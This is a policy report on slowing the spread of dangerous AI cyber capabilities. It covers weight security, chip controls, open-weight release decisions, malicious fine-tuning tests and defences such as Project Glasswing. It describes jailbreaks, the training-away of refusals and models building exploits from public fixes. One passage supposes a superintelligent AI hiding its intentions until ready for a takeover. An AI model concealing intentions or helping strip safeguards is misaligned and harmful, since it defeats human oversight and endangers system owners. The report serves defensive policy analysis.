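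Even if one company halts before release or blocks all copying, followers can learn from its rivals' models. They can also distil a strong open-weight model on their own computers, where no provider can cut off their access.

### Stealing weights and methods

Security keeps a follower from catching up in days by stealing the model's weights, but it doesn't slow the follower's own research. A developer can let fewer people and machines read the weights, keep them encrypted except when the model is running, and limit how fast data can leave the protected network.

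Limiting the speed of outgoing connections helps protect a model's weights because the file is so large. A model with 3 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 3 terabytes. A thief could send that over a connection of one gigabit per second in under seven hours. At a hundredth of that speed it would take about 28 days, which gives the security team much longer to notice. The slower connection can still carry ordinary text answers. However, a thief with physical access could bypass the limit by copying the file onto a drive.

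Nobody has published a good measurement of how much delay such security provides. Companies rarely describe failed attempts to steal their models, and successful thefts may go undetected. RAND judges that nobody can yet secure a model against the most capable state hackers, which suggests that security keeps out criminals and small groups better than it keeps out governments. A state that steals a model may also keep the theft secret, so outsiders may continue to plan for a lag that no longer exists.

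Methods are harder to protect than weights. Limits on network traffic can't stop an engineer from remembering the idea behind a more efficient training run and taking it to a new job. A company can restrict who learns about each method and stop publishing the details, but this also makes it harder for outside researchers to find mistakes.

Export law does little to stop hackers from stealing model weights. In January 2025, the United States introduced a licence requirement for sending the weights of some closed models abroad, as Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) describes. This might have stopped a company from moving its model to a badly protected data centre overseas. But the Commerce Department announced that May that it would not enforce the wider rule containing the requirement, and the November 2026 rule formally removed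 the control on weights.

### Why small followers escape

Frontier training takes tens of thousands of chips, which are hard to buy or rent unnoticed, and copying millions of answers from a leading developer's model leaves traces. Chip controls, cloud restrictions and security measures can therefore slow a company the size of Moonshot. They do less to slow a small group, which needs far fewer chips and copied answers.

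Under the November rule, a group could still rent about 760 H100s. Running them for three months at 40% of their peak speed of roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second each would let it train a model with about 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations, around a fortieth of the 10²⁶ that the July FRONTIER Act uses to define a frontier model. If algorithmic efficiency rises tenfold a year, the same amount of computation would be enough in about 20 months to train a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁶ operations today. Distillation could shorten that time.

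Like the FRONTIER Act's threshold, this limit would have to fall as training gets cheaper, but Commerce would then have to monitor thousands of universities and ordinary businesses. The rule also applies only to companies from certain countries, so a start-up in Texas or Paris can rent as many chips as it can afford.

Someone who downloads a finished model doesn't need to train anything, and running it takes too little computing power for limits on large purchases to matter. Chip controls, cloud rules and blocks on distillation can affect this person only before the weights are published, by delaying the company that publishes them. That delay is still valuable, because slowing Moonshot or Z.ai by three months also slows everyone waiting for their next model.

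The leading developer should tighten its security and block distillation by the first day of a halt, and preferably earlier. A government can refuse pending chip licences almost as quickly. If trailing developers are 4 to 6 months behind, a new cloud rule with a 90-day grace period would not affect existing customers until about half to three-quarters of that time had passed, so a government that expects to need such a rule should have it in force before any model fails a test.

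### Home-made chips, allies and rivalry

Export controls give Chinese companies a strong reason to buy from Huawei, and the income helps Huawei improve. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and have begun to train them. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by the Chinese company Meituan that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. If China stops needing American chips, the United States can no longer slow it down by restricting them.

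Defenders of the controls reply that China can't catch up soon. CFR says that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would leave Huawei with less than half of Nvidia's output. That looks overstated, since by Epoch AI's figures a 26-fold increase would match Nvidia's 2026 output. But Epoch AI also expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind until at least 2030, mainly because Huawei's manufacturer can't get the best lithography machines. China had also been developing its own chips for years before the AI boom, so it would probably have continued without the controls.

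The objection is stronger against permanent controls than against a temporary tightening during a halt, because a new chip factory can't help a follower within six months. It is also stronger for running models than for training them. Memory bandwidth often limits how fast a finished model can produce answers, and Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's newest chip may equal Nvidia's B300 in memory bandwidth per dollar.

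The November rule also hurts countries on good terms with the United States. Sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence, but buyers with American headquarters are exempt, which puts local companies at a disadvantage. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, that data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, and that banks had frozen loans. Commerce responds that these countries carry a higher risk of diversion, and the trade statistics support this. Commerce could reduce the harm by quickly approving local operators that pass an inspection and report their large customers.

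China's commerce ministry said the rule abused export controls and went against what the two countries' leaders had agreed. Its spokesperson threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). China's reaction matters for a halt because Chinese companies publish the strongest open-weight models, and China's cooperation could delay them more reliably than any export rule. If the United States restricts China's chips while American companies race ahead, Beijing can easily dismiss talk of safety as an excuse. The restrictions would be easier to defend if American companies had really stopped and the US government had said when it would lift them. The government could also offer to ease the restrictions in return for agreed limits on chips.

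## Deciding what to do about open-weight models

Chip controls and blocks on distillation can delay the next strong open-weight model, but they do little once its developer has published the weights. So the developer, and any government with power over it, has to decide before publication whether everyone should have the model.

### Why publishing weights is different

A company that sells access to a model through its own servers can correct mistakes after release. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that when the nonprofit Far.ai tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, from Google, and Grok 4.5, from xAI, it found hundreds of universal jailbreaks. Universal jailbreaks defeat a model's safeguards on almost any subject, but the two companies can patch the models, ban users who exploit the jailbreaks, or switch the models off.

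AISI points out that a developer permanently loses these options when it publishes weights. A downloader can train away the model's refusals and leave out the misuse filters and monitors, which are separate programs. The French company Mistral has released Shieldstral, a small model that screens text and images. Careful businesses may find it useful as a filter for an open model, but criminals won't install it.

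Recalling software from the internet rarely works. One example is ARTEX, a free program that coordinates several AI agents to break into a network. It was released in July 2026 for penetration testing, in which an organisation has its own defences attacked to find weaknesses, but criminals soon adopted it. According to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), ARTEX disappeared from the code-sharing site GitHub on October 8. A search of internet records up to November 24 found 8,427 exposed ARTEX control panels, and 7,596 of them, or 90%, first appeared after the removal. Some belonged to researchers and legitimate testers, but the removal didn't stop the program from spreading.

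Some open-weight models have almost no safeguards to remove. The nonprofit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 cyberattack tasks and biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses, and the model refused none of them. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber test on it. Refusals by GLM-5.2 might have stopped people who didn't know how to train them away.

### What open models are good for

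An organisation that runs a model on its own machines doesn't have to send its data to anyone. It can adapt the model to its work, and the developer can't change or withdraw it later. Open models are also cheap. On the AISI cyber tasks that the open model GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 both solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17, at the developers' advertised prices. Some safety research, including some of AISI's, also requires the weights.

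Open models can help defenders too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* argues that open models give defenders the same kind of abilities that attackers have, and that a few wealthy organisations would otherwise control those abilities. Moonshot adds that open models let more organisations check old software that rarely gets a security review.

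SaferAI's Henry Papadatos thinks the defensive benefit is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt. An open model helps the hospital only if someone there can use it and install the repairs. But a halt makes the benefit more important, since the halted developer will probably give its model only to selected defenders, leaving everyone else to rely on whatever open models exist.

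### Testing what an attacker could make of the model

The least restrictive option is to let developers publish a model's weights after they have tried to make it as dangerous as possible through further training. OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss this way before releasing it in August 2025, and its paper *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* calls the method malicious fine-tuning.

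For biology, the researchers collected tasks related to creating a threat and trained gpt-oss on them using reinforcement learning with web browsing. For cyberattacks, they trained it to solve capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which the solver breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. They then compared the altered models with other open and closed models.

Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was below the company's High threshold in both fields. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might have slightly increased what was possible in biology, but it did not advance the frontier much. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the model.

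This is a much better test for an open model than counting refusals, because it measures what the model can still do after an attacker has removed them. But OpenAI could test only the training methods it knew in 2025, and attackers can keep improving theirs for as long as they have the weights. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reports that people who look for software flaws are getting better at using open-weight models to find them. A developer should therefore leave a margin between the test result and the threshold.

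The method also gave OpenAI a reassuring result partly because gpt-oss was weak. Today's open models are much stronger. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the security company Irregular found GLM-5.3 could complete 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model. Malicious fine-tuning could only raise that score.

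Public testing of later models has often been less demanding. AISI made no special effort to increase the abilities of the open models it tested in July, and Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2. A government institute could carry out malicious fine-tuning for developers that lack the staff or don't want to do it themselves, if it received the weights before their public release.

### Removing dangerous training data

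A developer can also try to keep a model from learning the dangerous skill. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro and published an unusually clear comparison, which *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes in detail.

Moonshot noticed that the model got better at finding and exploiting software flaws as later training continued. It traced the improvement to security material in the general data for an intermediate training stage and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning. Before publishing the weights, it removed both but kept general coding tasks.

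It then tested a version trained with the security material and the version it planned to release. Each version had to exploit recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with its usual protections switched on. Each received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code chosen by the attacker.

| Model | Tasks solved on Moonshot's test |
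|---|---:|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, security material removed (released) | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, security material kept (not released) | 90.5% |

Without filtering, the score would have risen by 57.2 percentage points from one model to the next. Filtering removed 9.5 points, about a sixth, of that gain. It doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but an attacker often needs only one working flaw. If the attempts are independent, an attacker with two flaws to try would fail at both about 4% of the time with the released, filtered model and 1% of the time with the unfiltered one.

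Most of the hacking ability therefore seems to have come from general training, including coding. A model that can read a large program, find a mistake and test a repair already has much of what it needs to exploit the mistake. Removing those abilities would also remove the skill that customers want most. Moonshot also started filtering late. K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of K3, so the filtering could not remove what K3 had already learned.

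Filtering from the start of training might work better, and better still in biology, where an ordinary user has little need for the most dangerous material. Moonshot's experiment doesn't test either possibility. It also doesn't show how much work it would take to train the missing skill back in, which matters most for open weights. A developer could find out by applying OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning to the filtered model.

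Moonshot says it aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", as AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports. The company says K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been on sale for at least three months. But closed models have filters and account bans, so an open model can trail them and still greatly increase what an unmonitored attacker can do. The best existing open model is a better comparison. DeepSeek V4.1-Flash scored slightly higher than the filtered K3.1 Pro on Moonshot's test, which suggests that K3.1 Pro added little danger on those tasks. The unfiltered version would have beaten the previous high for open models by about 5 points.

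### Delaying publication

Under staged publication, a developer first offers the model through its own servers and publishes the weights later. In the meantime, outsiders can test the model, and the developer can still decide to withhold the weights. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on July 16 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. UK AISI and CAISI tested it during those 11 days. With K3.1 Pro, Moonshot allowed 12 days between launch and publication.

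Eleven days is long enough to run a set of tests but not to act on a bad result. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that the institutes found K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting cyberattacks. The institutes could not order Moonshot to wait, and it published the weights. The decision was defensible because the tests had also shown that K3 was well behind the best closed models, but nobody outside the company had a say in it.

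A longer delay before releasing the weights would help defenders more than almost anything else a follower could do. In the earlier hypothetical case, holding back the weights for three months would remove the dangerous period. The follower could meanwhile keep selling access through its own servers, so it would lose much less than by stopping work. It would need to maintain good safeguards on those servers, or attackers could use the hosted version.

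The developer should decide when to publish based on evidence, such as test results and the progress of repairs, because a fixed date may arrive before defenders are ready. Promising a date makes it harder to wait, since customers and investors will expect the company to keep its promise.

### Duties on hosting sites and cloud providers

A law could require websites that distribute models to refuse weights that had not passed a test, and to remove any later found to be dangerous. A few sites distribute most models, so inspectors could enforce this rule more easily than a rule that applied to every user. It would mainly stop casual downloaders. Experience with ARTEX suggests that determined users would find copies elsewhere, though a model of several terabytes is much harder to share than a small program.

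Large models also need expensive hardware. At one byte per parameter, a model with 3 trillion parameters would fill the memory of about 38 Nvidia H100 chips. Compressing it to half a byte per parameter would reduce that to about 19, but few people own even that many. Most people who wanted to run the strongest open models would have to rent servers, which would give cloud providers some control. Providers could check customers' identities and suspend those whose servers were attacking others.

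A provider can see unusual outgoing traffic without reading a customer's files. Requiring it to check which model each customer runs would be far more intrusive, and would remove some of the privacy that makes open models useful. Attackers could also avoid the check by using stolen servers, providers in other countries, or smaller models. *Agentic attackers are ramping up without frontier models* (Vehent, 2026) says that the recent ARTEX attacks used mid-tier open-weight models and well-known techniques. Controls aimed at users of the largest models would have missed them.

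### A legal bar above a capability threshold

The strictest option is to forbid anyone from publishing the weights of a model above a given level of ability. The law would have to apply this threshold to the model after malicious fine-tuning, because otherwise a developer could pass by adding refusals that a downloader would remove. The law should also specify who runs the test and how a developer can appeal.

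A regulator does less harm by blocking a harmless model than by allowing a harmful one to be published, because the developer can publish the harmless model once better evidence is available, but nobody can withdraw the harmful one. But a ban that lasted for years would leave a few companies and governments in control of the most capable AI, and would shut out researchers who need the weights.

Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that only some dangers justify action before any harm occurs. A superintelligent AI planning a takeover would hide its intentions until it was ready, so waiting for a warning would be foolish. But criminals who hack with open models would cause visible damage, perhaps billions of dollars' worth, and society could respond as it happened.

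If a law comes only after an open-weight model has caused damage, criminals would still have that model and every other one already published. Waiting is still reasonable if each new model makes attacks only a little worse and defenders can adjust. It is a much worse policy for biological weapons, because the first clear warning might be an epidemic.

For cyberattack, the strength of the case for a bar depends on how much harm open models actually do. The amount of harm became a practical question in the autumn of 2026.

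### The dispute over actual harm

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, it warned that the consequences could be severe if the model's abilities spread. The podcaster Rob Wiblin said that Mythos would be "an actual disaster" in the hands of criminals or hostile states. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models in his newsletter Interconnects, thought the alarm was misguided. His article *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* did accept that the danger to computer systems was more tangible than the dangers people had feared from earlier open models.

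By early autumn GLM-5.3, which he considered as capable as Mythos in the relevant sense, had been available for download for over a month, and he saw little public evidence that much had changed. He went further and concluded that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Mythos's weights had leaked in April. He thought attacks would have increased, but as an acceleration of existing trends rather than a sudden jump in danger.

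A few weeks later, a wave of serious flaws emerged in widely used software, including flaws in GitLab and one known as PHP2Shell. Some people called the wave "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his view but said he was nervous about it. He was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry maintains software, though he thought the word suited people who, like him, had already expected difficulty. He gave more credit to those who had predicted a period of instability, but still thought people would muddle through.

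Lambert points out that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. Epoch AI's researchers used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could steal files from the computer of anyone who visited it with Firefox. A criminal would still have to get victims to visit the site before they updated Firefox.

One weakness in his claim about April is that selected defenders had been using Mythos Preview to find and repair flaws for about five months by the time GLM-5.3 appeared. If Mythos had leaked in April, attackers would have had it before that work was done. The modest harm in the first weeks after GLM-5.3's release may therefore show that the delay was useful rather than unnecessary.

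### What the agencies reported

The clearest official account of the attacks comes from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which said on November 24 that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The NCSC mainly blamed the wide availability of attack programs such as ARTEX, combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell unauthorised access to closed models. It did not say how many attacks used open models and how many used resellers.

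The NCSC also said that none of the weaknesses under attack were new, and that the programs' tools gave typical attackers nothing they couldn't already get. The AI agents worked faster, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run. Ordinary good security would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen. The attacks are easy to detect for now, though future programs may be stealthier.

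Three weeks earlier, the NCSC had described a surge in the flaws that software companies were finding and fixing. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in attackers exploiting flaws. Both statements could be true if AI was helping people find many new flaws while most attackers were still using old ones.

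The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026), published on December 5, describes campaigns since at least October against organisations worldwide, including governments and police. ("Super intelligence" is the US administration's preferred term for AI.) The FBI names ARTEX as one of the programs involved, but ARTEX works with whatever language model its user chooses, so its presence doesn't show that an attacker used an open-weight model. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) adds that the FBI identified no perpetrators, and that the US cybersecurity agency CISA had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools.

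Private researchers have found more direct links to particular models. According to Bloomberg's *China's Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026), researchers said in August that Chinese state-affiliated hackers were using DeepSeek and had more than doubled their attacks since they began handing routine tasks to AI. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes a China-linked group that used ARTEX with DeepSeek and another commercial model. Trent (2026) says in *ARTEX at Scale* that the group targeted more than 200 organisations in 11 days, with a human operator directing the agents.

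CrowdStrike, a security company, recovered records of the agents' work from the attackers' own server, which is strong evidence of what tools they used. CrowdStrike also says the group broke deeply into the foreign ministries of two Latin American countries. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) notes that neither CrowdStrike nor the press report on its findings cited confirmation from a government or a victim. Using DeepSeek doesn't prove the group downloaded the model's weights, because DeepSeek also sells access through its own servers, where it could ban an attacker.

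| What happened | How well established | Link to open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted attacks rose from September | NCSC's own observation, without published totals | One of several causes the NCSC names |
| Attackers targeted critical sectors from October | FBI reports and investigations | ARTEX can run on open or closed models |
| One group targeted over 200 organisations | CrowdStrike's recovered records | The group used DeepSeek, perhaps through a hosted service |
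| Seven South Korean financial companies disclosed breaches | The companies' own disclosures | Vehent attributes the ARTEX attacks to mid-tier open-weight models |
| Reports of new software flaws surged | NCSC and public records | Defenders and attackers both use AI to find flaws, with open and closed models |

The timing doesn't settle the question either. The rise began around when Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, but ARTEX, a free attack program, had come out in July, and the FBI says attackers were using it by August. ARTEX might have caused much of the rise even with older models.

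Open models probably made these attacks cheaper and harder to stop, but the evidence doesn't show how many would have happened anyway. The evidence fits Lambert's prediction of an acceleration better than predictions of immediate disaster. But it is weak evidence about the strongest open models, because most of the attackers whose methods are known didn't need them. A law against publishing models as capable as Mythos would have prevented few of the attacks Vehent describes, because mid-tier models would still have been available.

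### When another country's developer publishes the weights

A government can forbid its own companies to host or use a foreign model, but attackers abroad and criminals at home will ignore the ban, and local defenders would lose a useful tool. A narrower rule could keep an untested model out of power stations or government offices, where it might behave badly. Irregular found in separate tests that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions. The narrower rule would protect the model's users but wouldn't stop attackers from using it.

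Forbidding domestic developers to publish model weights is more useful when they are ahead of foreign ones. If only an American company has a model with a dangerous cyber ability, an open model with the same ability typically follows 4 to 7 months later, and keeping the company's weights private preserves whatever remains of that lag. Once a foreign developer has published an equally capable model, the rule prevents little further harm and sends users to the foreign model. A regulator could then reconsider the threshold for cyberattack, but it should be slower to do so for biology, because a second model may be easier to use or better at a step where the first one fails.

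US policy has at times been stricter with closed models than with open ones. The Next Web reported that the White House's voluntary framework covered certain closed models but, at that stage, no open-source ones. Such a framework could delay a closed model that has filters and monitoring, while an open rival with neither is released immediately. Including open models would at least give officials early test results, though a foreign developer could decline to take part.

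A government has more influence before a foreign developer publishes a model's weights. It can test the hosted version at launch, as the British and American institutes did with K3, and privately give the developer any evidence of danger. It could also make early access to the weights a condition of selling to government agencies. Neither would stop a developer determined to publish, but Moonshot's decision to filter its training data suggests that at least one Chinese developer cares how much its models help attackers.

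The Chinese government could do much more, since it can give orders to Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek. In October, it proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting exports of tools that use AI to find software flaws. If officials treated publishing weights as an export, rules like these could stop the strongest hacking models from leaving China. But the proposal was still open for public comment, and President Xi Jinping has supported open weights while stressing human control over AI. Graham Webster of Stanford notes that China's existing AI rules focus more on political content and social stability than on catastrophic misuse.

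## Preparing defences before the capability spreads

Export rules, chip controls and a longer wait before publication might each delay the next strong hacking model, but none of them would stop the ability from spreading eventually. Defenders should therefore treat the replication lag as working time. For cyberattack they can expect about 4 to 7 months, so the work needs to start on the day of the test result, in roughly this order:

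1. Tell the government and the organisations most at risk.
2. Decide which details to withhold from everyone else.
3. Give the model to vetted defenders.
4. Repair the most exposed and most important targets.
5. Check that the repairs have reached users.

The developer can do the first three within days or weeks. The last two take longer and depend mostly on people outside the company.

### Whom to tell, and how much

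The developer should first report the result to a government testing body, such as CAISI or AISI, and to the national cybersecurity agency, such as CISA. These agencies need enough detail to check the result, including what the model did, what it cost and how much human help it had. Software companies need to know about the specific flaws in their products. Hospitals and water companies can do little with either kind of information, so they need a list of systems to update or disconnect.

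A public warning reaches far more defenders than private calls. It also reveals to trailing developers that the capability is achievable, and any detail about how the model acquired it gives them a place to start. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. In August, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find flaws by having it practise in controlled environments.

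The announcement may have made little difference to Z.ai, because every developer could see the trend. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says that language models found under 20% of the flaws in one public benchmark at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. A warning reveals more when few people expect the ability, as with a new way to make a biological weapon. In that case, the developer should tell governments in confidence before saying anything in public.

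A developer can usually publish what kind of cyberattack to expect, roughly when to expect it, and how to prepare, without revealing the training method or any working attack. But too much secrecy stops other developers from checking for the same weakness, as happened with the Commerce Department's June order.

### How researchers disclose software flaws

Security researchers face a smaller version of this problem when they find a software flaw. They usually report it privately to the software's maintainers and publish it later, a practice called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives the customary timing as 90 days after discovery or, if a fix comes sooner, about 45 days after the fix. The wait gives users time to update, and the deadline pressures maintainers who might otherwise ignore the report.

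From January 1, 2027, Anthropic will cut its disclosure deadline to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 days for others. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) explains that the old rules were based on the assumption that two people were unlikely to find the same flaw independently. Increasingly, if one model can find a flaw, another can too.

Suppose someone else has a 30% chance of finding a particular flaw each month. Over 90 days, the chance rises to 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. If the monthly chance were 3%, waiting 90 days instead of one month would raise it to only about 9%, and the extra time for repairs would probably be worth the risk.

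A shorter deadline helps only if maintainers can meet it, because publishing an unfixed flaw reveals it to attackers. Anthropic will therefore agree to longer deadlines for software that is hard to update, such as that used in critical infrastructure, and for flaws that require changes to a shared technical standard. If attackers are already using a flaw, the deadline stays at seven days.

A dangerous AI ability has no single maintainer who can repair it, and it may threaten thousands of programs at once. But a developer could still copy the main features of this system by first reporting the ability confidentially, then warning the public by a fixed date, or sooner if a follower is about to publish a similar model. Keeping the warning private for 90 days would use up about two-fifths to three-quarters of a 4- to 7-month lag, so 30 days is a better starting point.

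### Project Glasswing

Trusted access means giving a dangerous model only to vetted users. The main trial so far is Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview, starting on April 7, 2026. They included technology companies such as Cisco and Cloudflare, and at least one bank.

After a month, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws in their own software that they or the model rated as high or critical severity. Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier Claude model.

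Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and which many companies build into their products. By May 22, people had repaired only a small fraction of what the model found there:

| Stage | High- or critical-severity flaws |
|---|---:|
| Model's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Assessed by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as real and serious | 1,094 |
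| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Some of the 530 reports went unchecked to maintainers who had asked for them. The average serious flaw took two weeks to patch, and many maintainers are volunteers. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Companies repairing their own code moved much faster, patching over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with a weaker, publicly available Claude model.

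### What Glasswing achieved

Repair figures were low in May partly because most of the reports were recent, but the backlog kept growing. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public record on November 2, with only 217 marked as fixed. In the previous eight weeks, Anthropic had added 11,813 findings and 15 fixes to the record.

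The comparison exaggerates the problem, which VulnCheck calls "a staggering failure". The record covers Anthropic's scan of open-source software and leaves out flaws that partners repaired in their own products. Most of the candidate flaws were also still unchecked in October, when people had reviewed only about 6,000 of the more than 29,000 that Anthropic had found.

Anthropic's counts of repaired flaws also differ. In September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) noted that the company's dashboard showed 421 patched flaws while its detailed record showed 202. In late November, *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (EconoTimes, 2026) relayed a figure of 629 patched out of 5,087 covered by the company's disclosure programme. That is about 12%, close to the 14% of reported serious flaws that maintainers had patched in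 May.

Many of the flaws were also less serious than Claude had estimated. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude put 91.5% in the top two severity categories and the maintainers put 51.3% there. VulnCheck reports that the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's newer scanning service. They confirmed six as low severity and had not yet assessed the other nine. Each exaggerated report takes up maintainers' time, which the repair effort is short of.

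The security expert Bruce Schneier doubts that Mythos was better at finding flaws than other models. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, he complains that Anthropic withheld the details and expected people to trust it. Anthropic had a good reason to withhold details of unrepaired flaws, but it could have let an independent body check the totals.

VulnCheck found that attackers had used only two of the 442 published flaws it credits to Anthropic. The flaws may have been of little use to attackers, or defenders may have repaired them in time. Either way, the results suggest that trusted access works well for organisations that can change their own code. Volunteer maintainers need staff and money as well as a list of flaws.

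### Who was left out

The first group included few organisations from power, water, healthcare, communications or hardware. On June 2, Anthropic announced about 150 more members in over 15 countries, partly to fill these gaps. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools, so the programme reached at most about one in a thousand of them.

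In the same announcement, Anthropic said it expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, so a water company that joined in June could use Mythos Preview for about three months before criminals could download a similar model.

Some government defenders also had to wait. Defense One (2026) reported, citing an unnamed official, that CISA received access only around June and that the White House had not yet set clear rules for using the model. CEPA's *Europe Should Blame Itself for Its Mythos Exclusion* says that Europe at first had no institutional access and no hands-on briefing. It blames European regulation, a shortage of AI expertise and Washington's distrust of its allies. LaCasse reports in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* that OpenAI was offering the Commission access to its own model in May. CPO Magazine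 reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was among the organisations due to join Glasswing in June.

Every extra user makes theft or misuse more likely, so Anthropic had a reason to start with a small group. Giving most defenders only some of the model's abilities is one way to reach more of them safely. In October, Anthropic combined Glasswing and its programme for verifying security professionals into three levels of access, according to Todd in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*.

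Anthropic also had to decide whose systems to protect first, which is as much a public decision as a commercial one. Before a model fails a test, governments and developers should agree on a list of essential defenders and check the defenders' security. CISA and its foreign counterparts could then start work in the first week after a failure.

### Choosing what to repair first

When there are more flaws than maintainers can fix, the order of repairs greatly affects how much harm they prevent. Suppose a team has 20 weeks to repair 600 flaws and can fix 10 a week. Fixing 200 flaws in random order would remove about a third of the expected harm. If the worst 100 flaws account for 80% of the harm, fixing those first would remove that 80% in ten weeks.

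The worst flaws are usually in software that attackers can reach over the internet, that many organisations use, or that controls something people depend on, such as a power grid. The Glasswing ratings show that the model's own severity score is a poor way to rank flaws. People who know the software need to check at least the highest-ranked reports.

Developers can reduce the maintainers' work by sending a proposed patch with each report and agreeing with them on how many reports to send at a time. Anthropic says it does both where it can. A government could pay engineers to help the most important open-source projects, which would probably do more good than another round of scanning.

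Some equipment can't be repaired within the replication lag, because replacing it takes years or means shutting down a factory. Its owners can disconnect it from the internet, require a second proof of identity at login, and keep good activity logs so they notice an intruder. These steps help against flaws nobody has found yet. They also fit the NCSC's conclusion that ordinary good security would have prevented nearly all the attacks it saw in autumn 2026.

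### Getting repairs to users

A repair protects people only once they install it. Open-source developers often publish the repaired code before the update reaches users. During this delay, called the patch gap, an attacker can study the change to work out what was wrong.

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) summarises Epoch AI's test of whether an open-weight model could take advantage of this gap. GLM-5.3 built working attacks on all six Firefox versions released between September 17 and October 26, using only information public when each version came out. It had up to 48 hours for each version, and its fastest success took 12 hours. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and no provider's safeguards blocked the work.

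The whole Firefox project cost over $100,000, including building a realistic offline test environment, so a newcomer might pay much more than $1,000 for a first attack. The attacks on the most recent versions also needed a separate, unpublished flaw. The researchers reported it and Mozilla fixed it on October 27, which should make similar attacks harder. Spending about the same amount on Google's Chrome browser produced no successful attack, though a stronger model or better instructions might produce one.

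Even the weekly update schedule that Firefox and Chrome now follow may be too slow. If developers published fixes evenly through the week and shipped each one in the next release, five out of seven would be public for more than two days before users got them. An attacker who needed two days to turn a fix into an exploit could use any of those, and one who needed 12 hours could use about 93% of all fixes.

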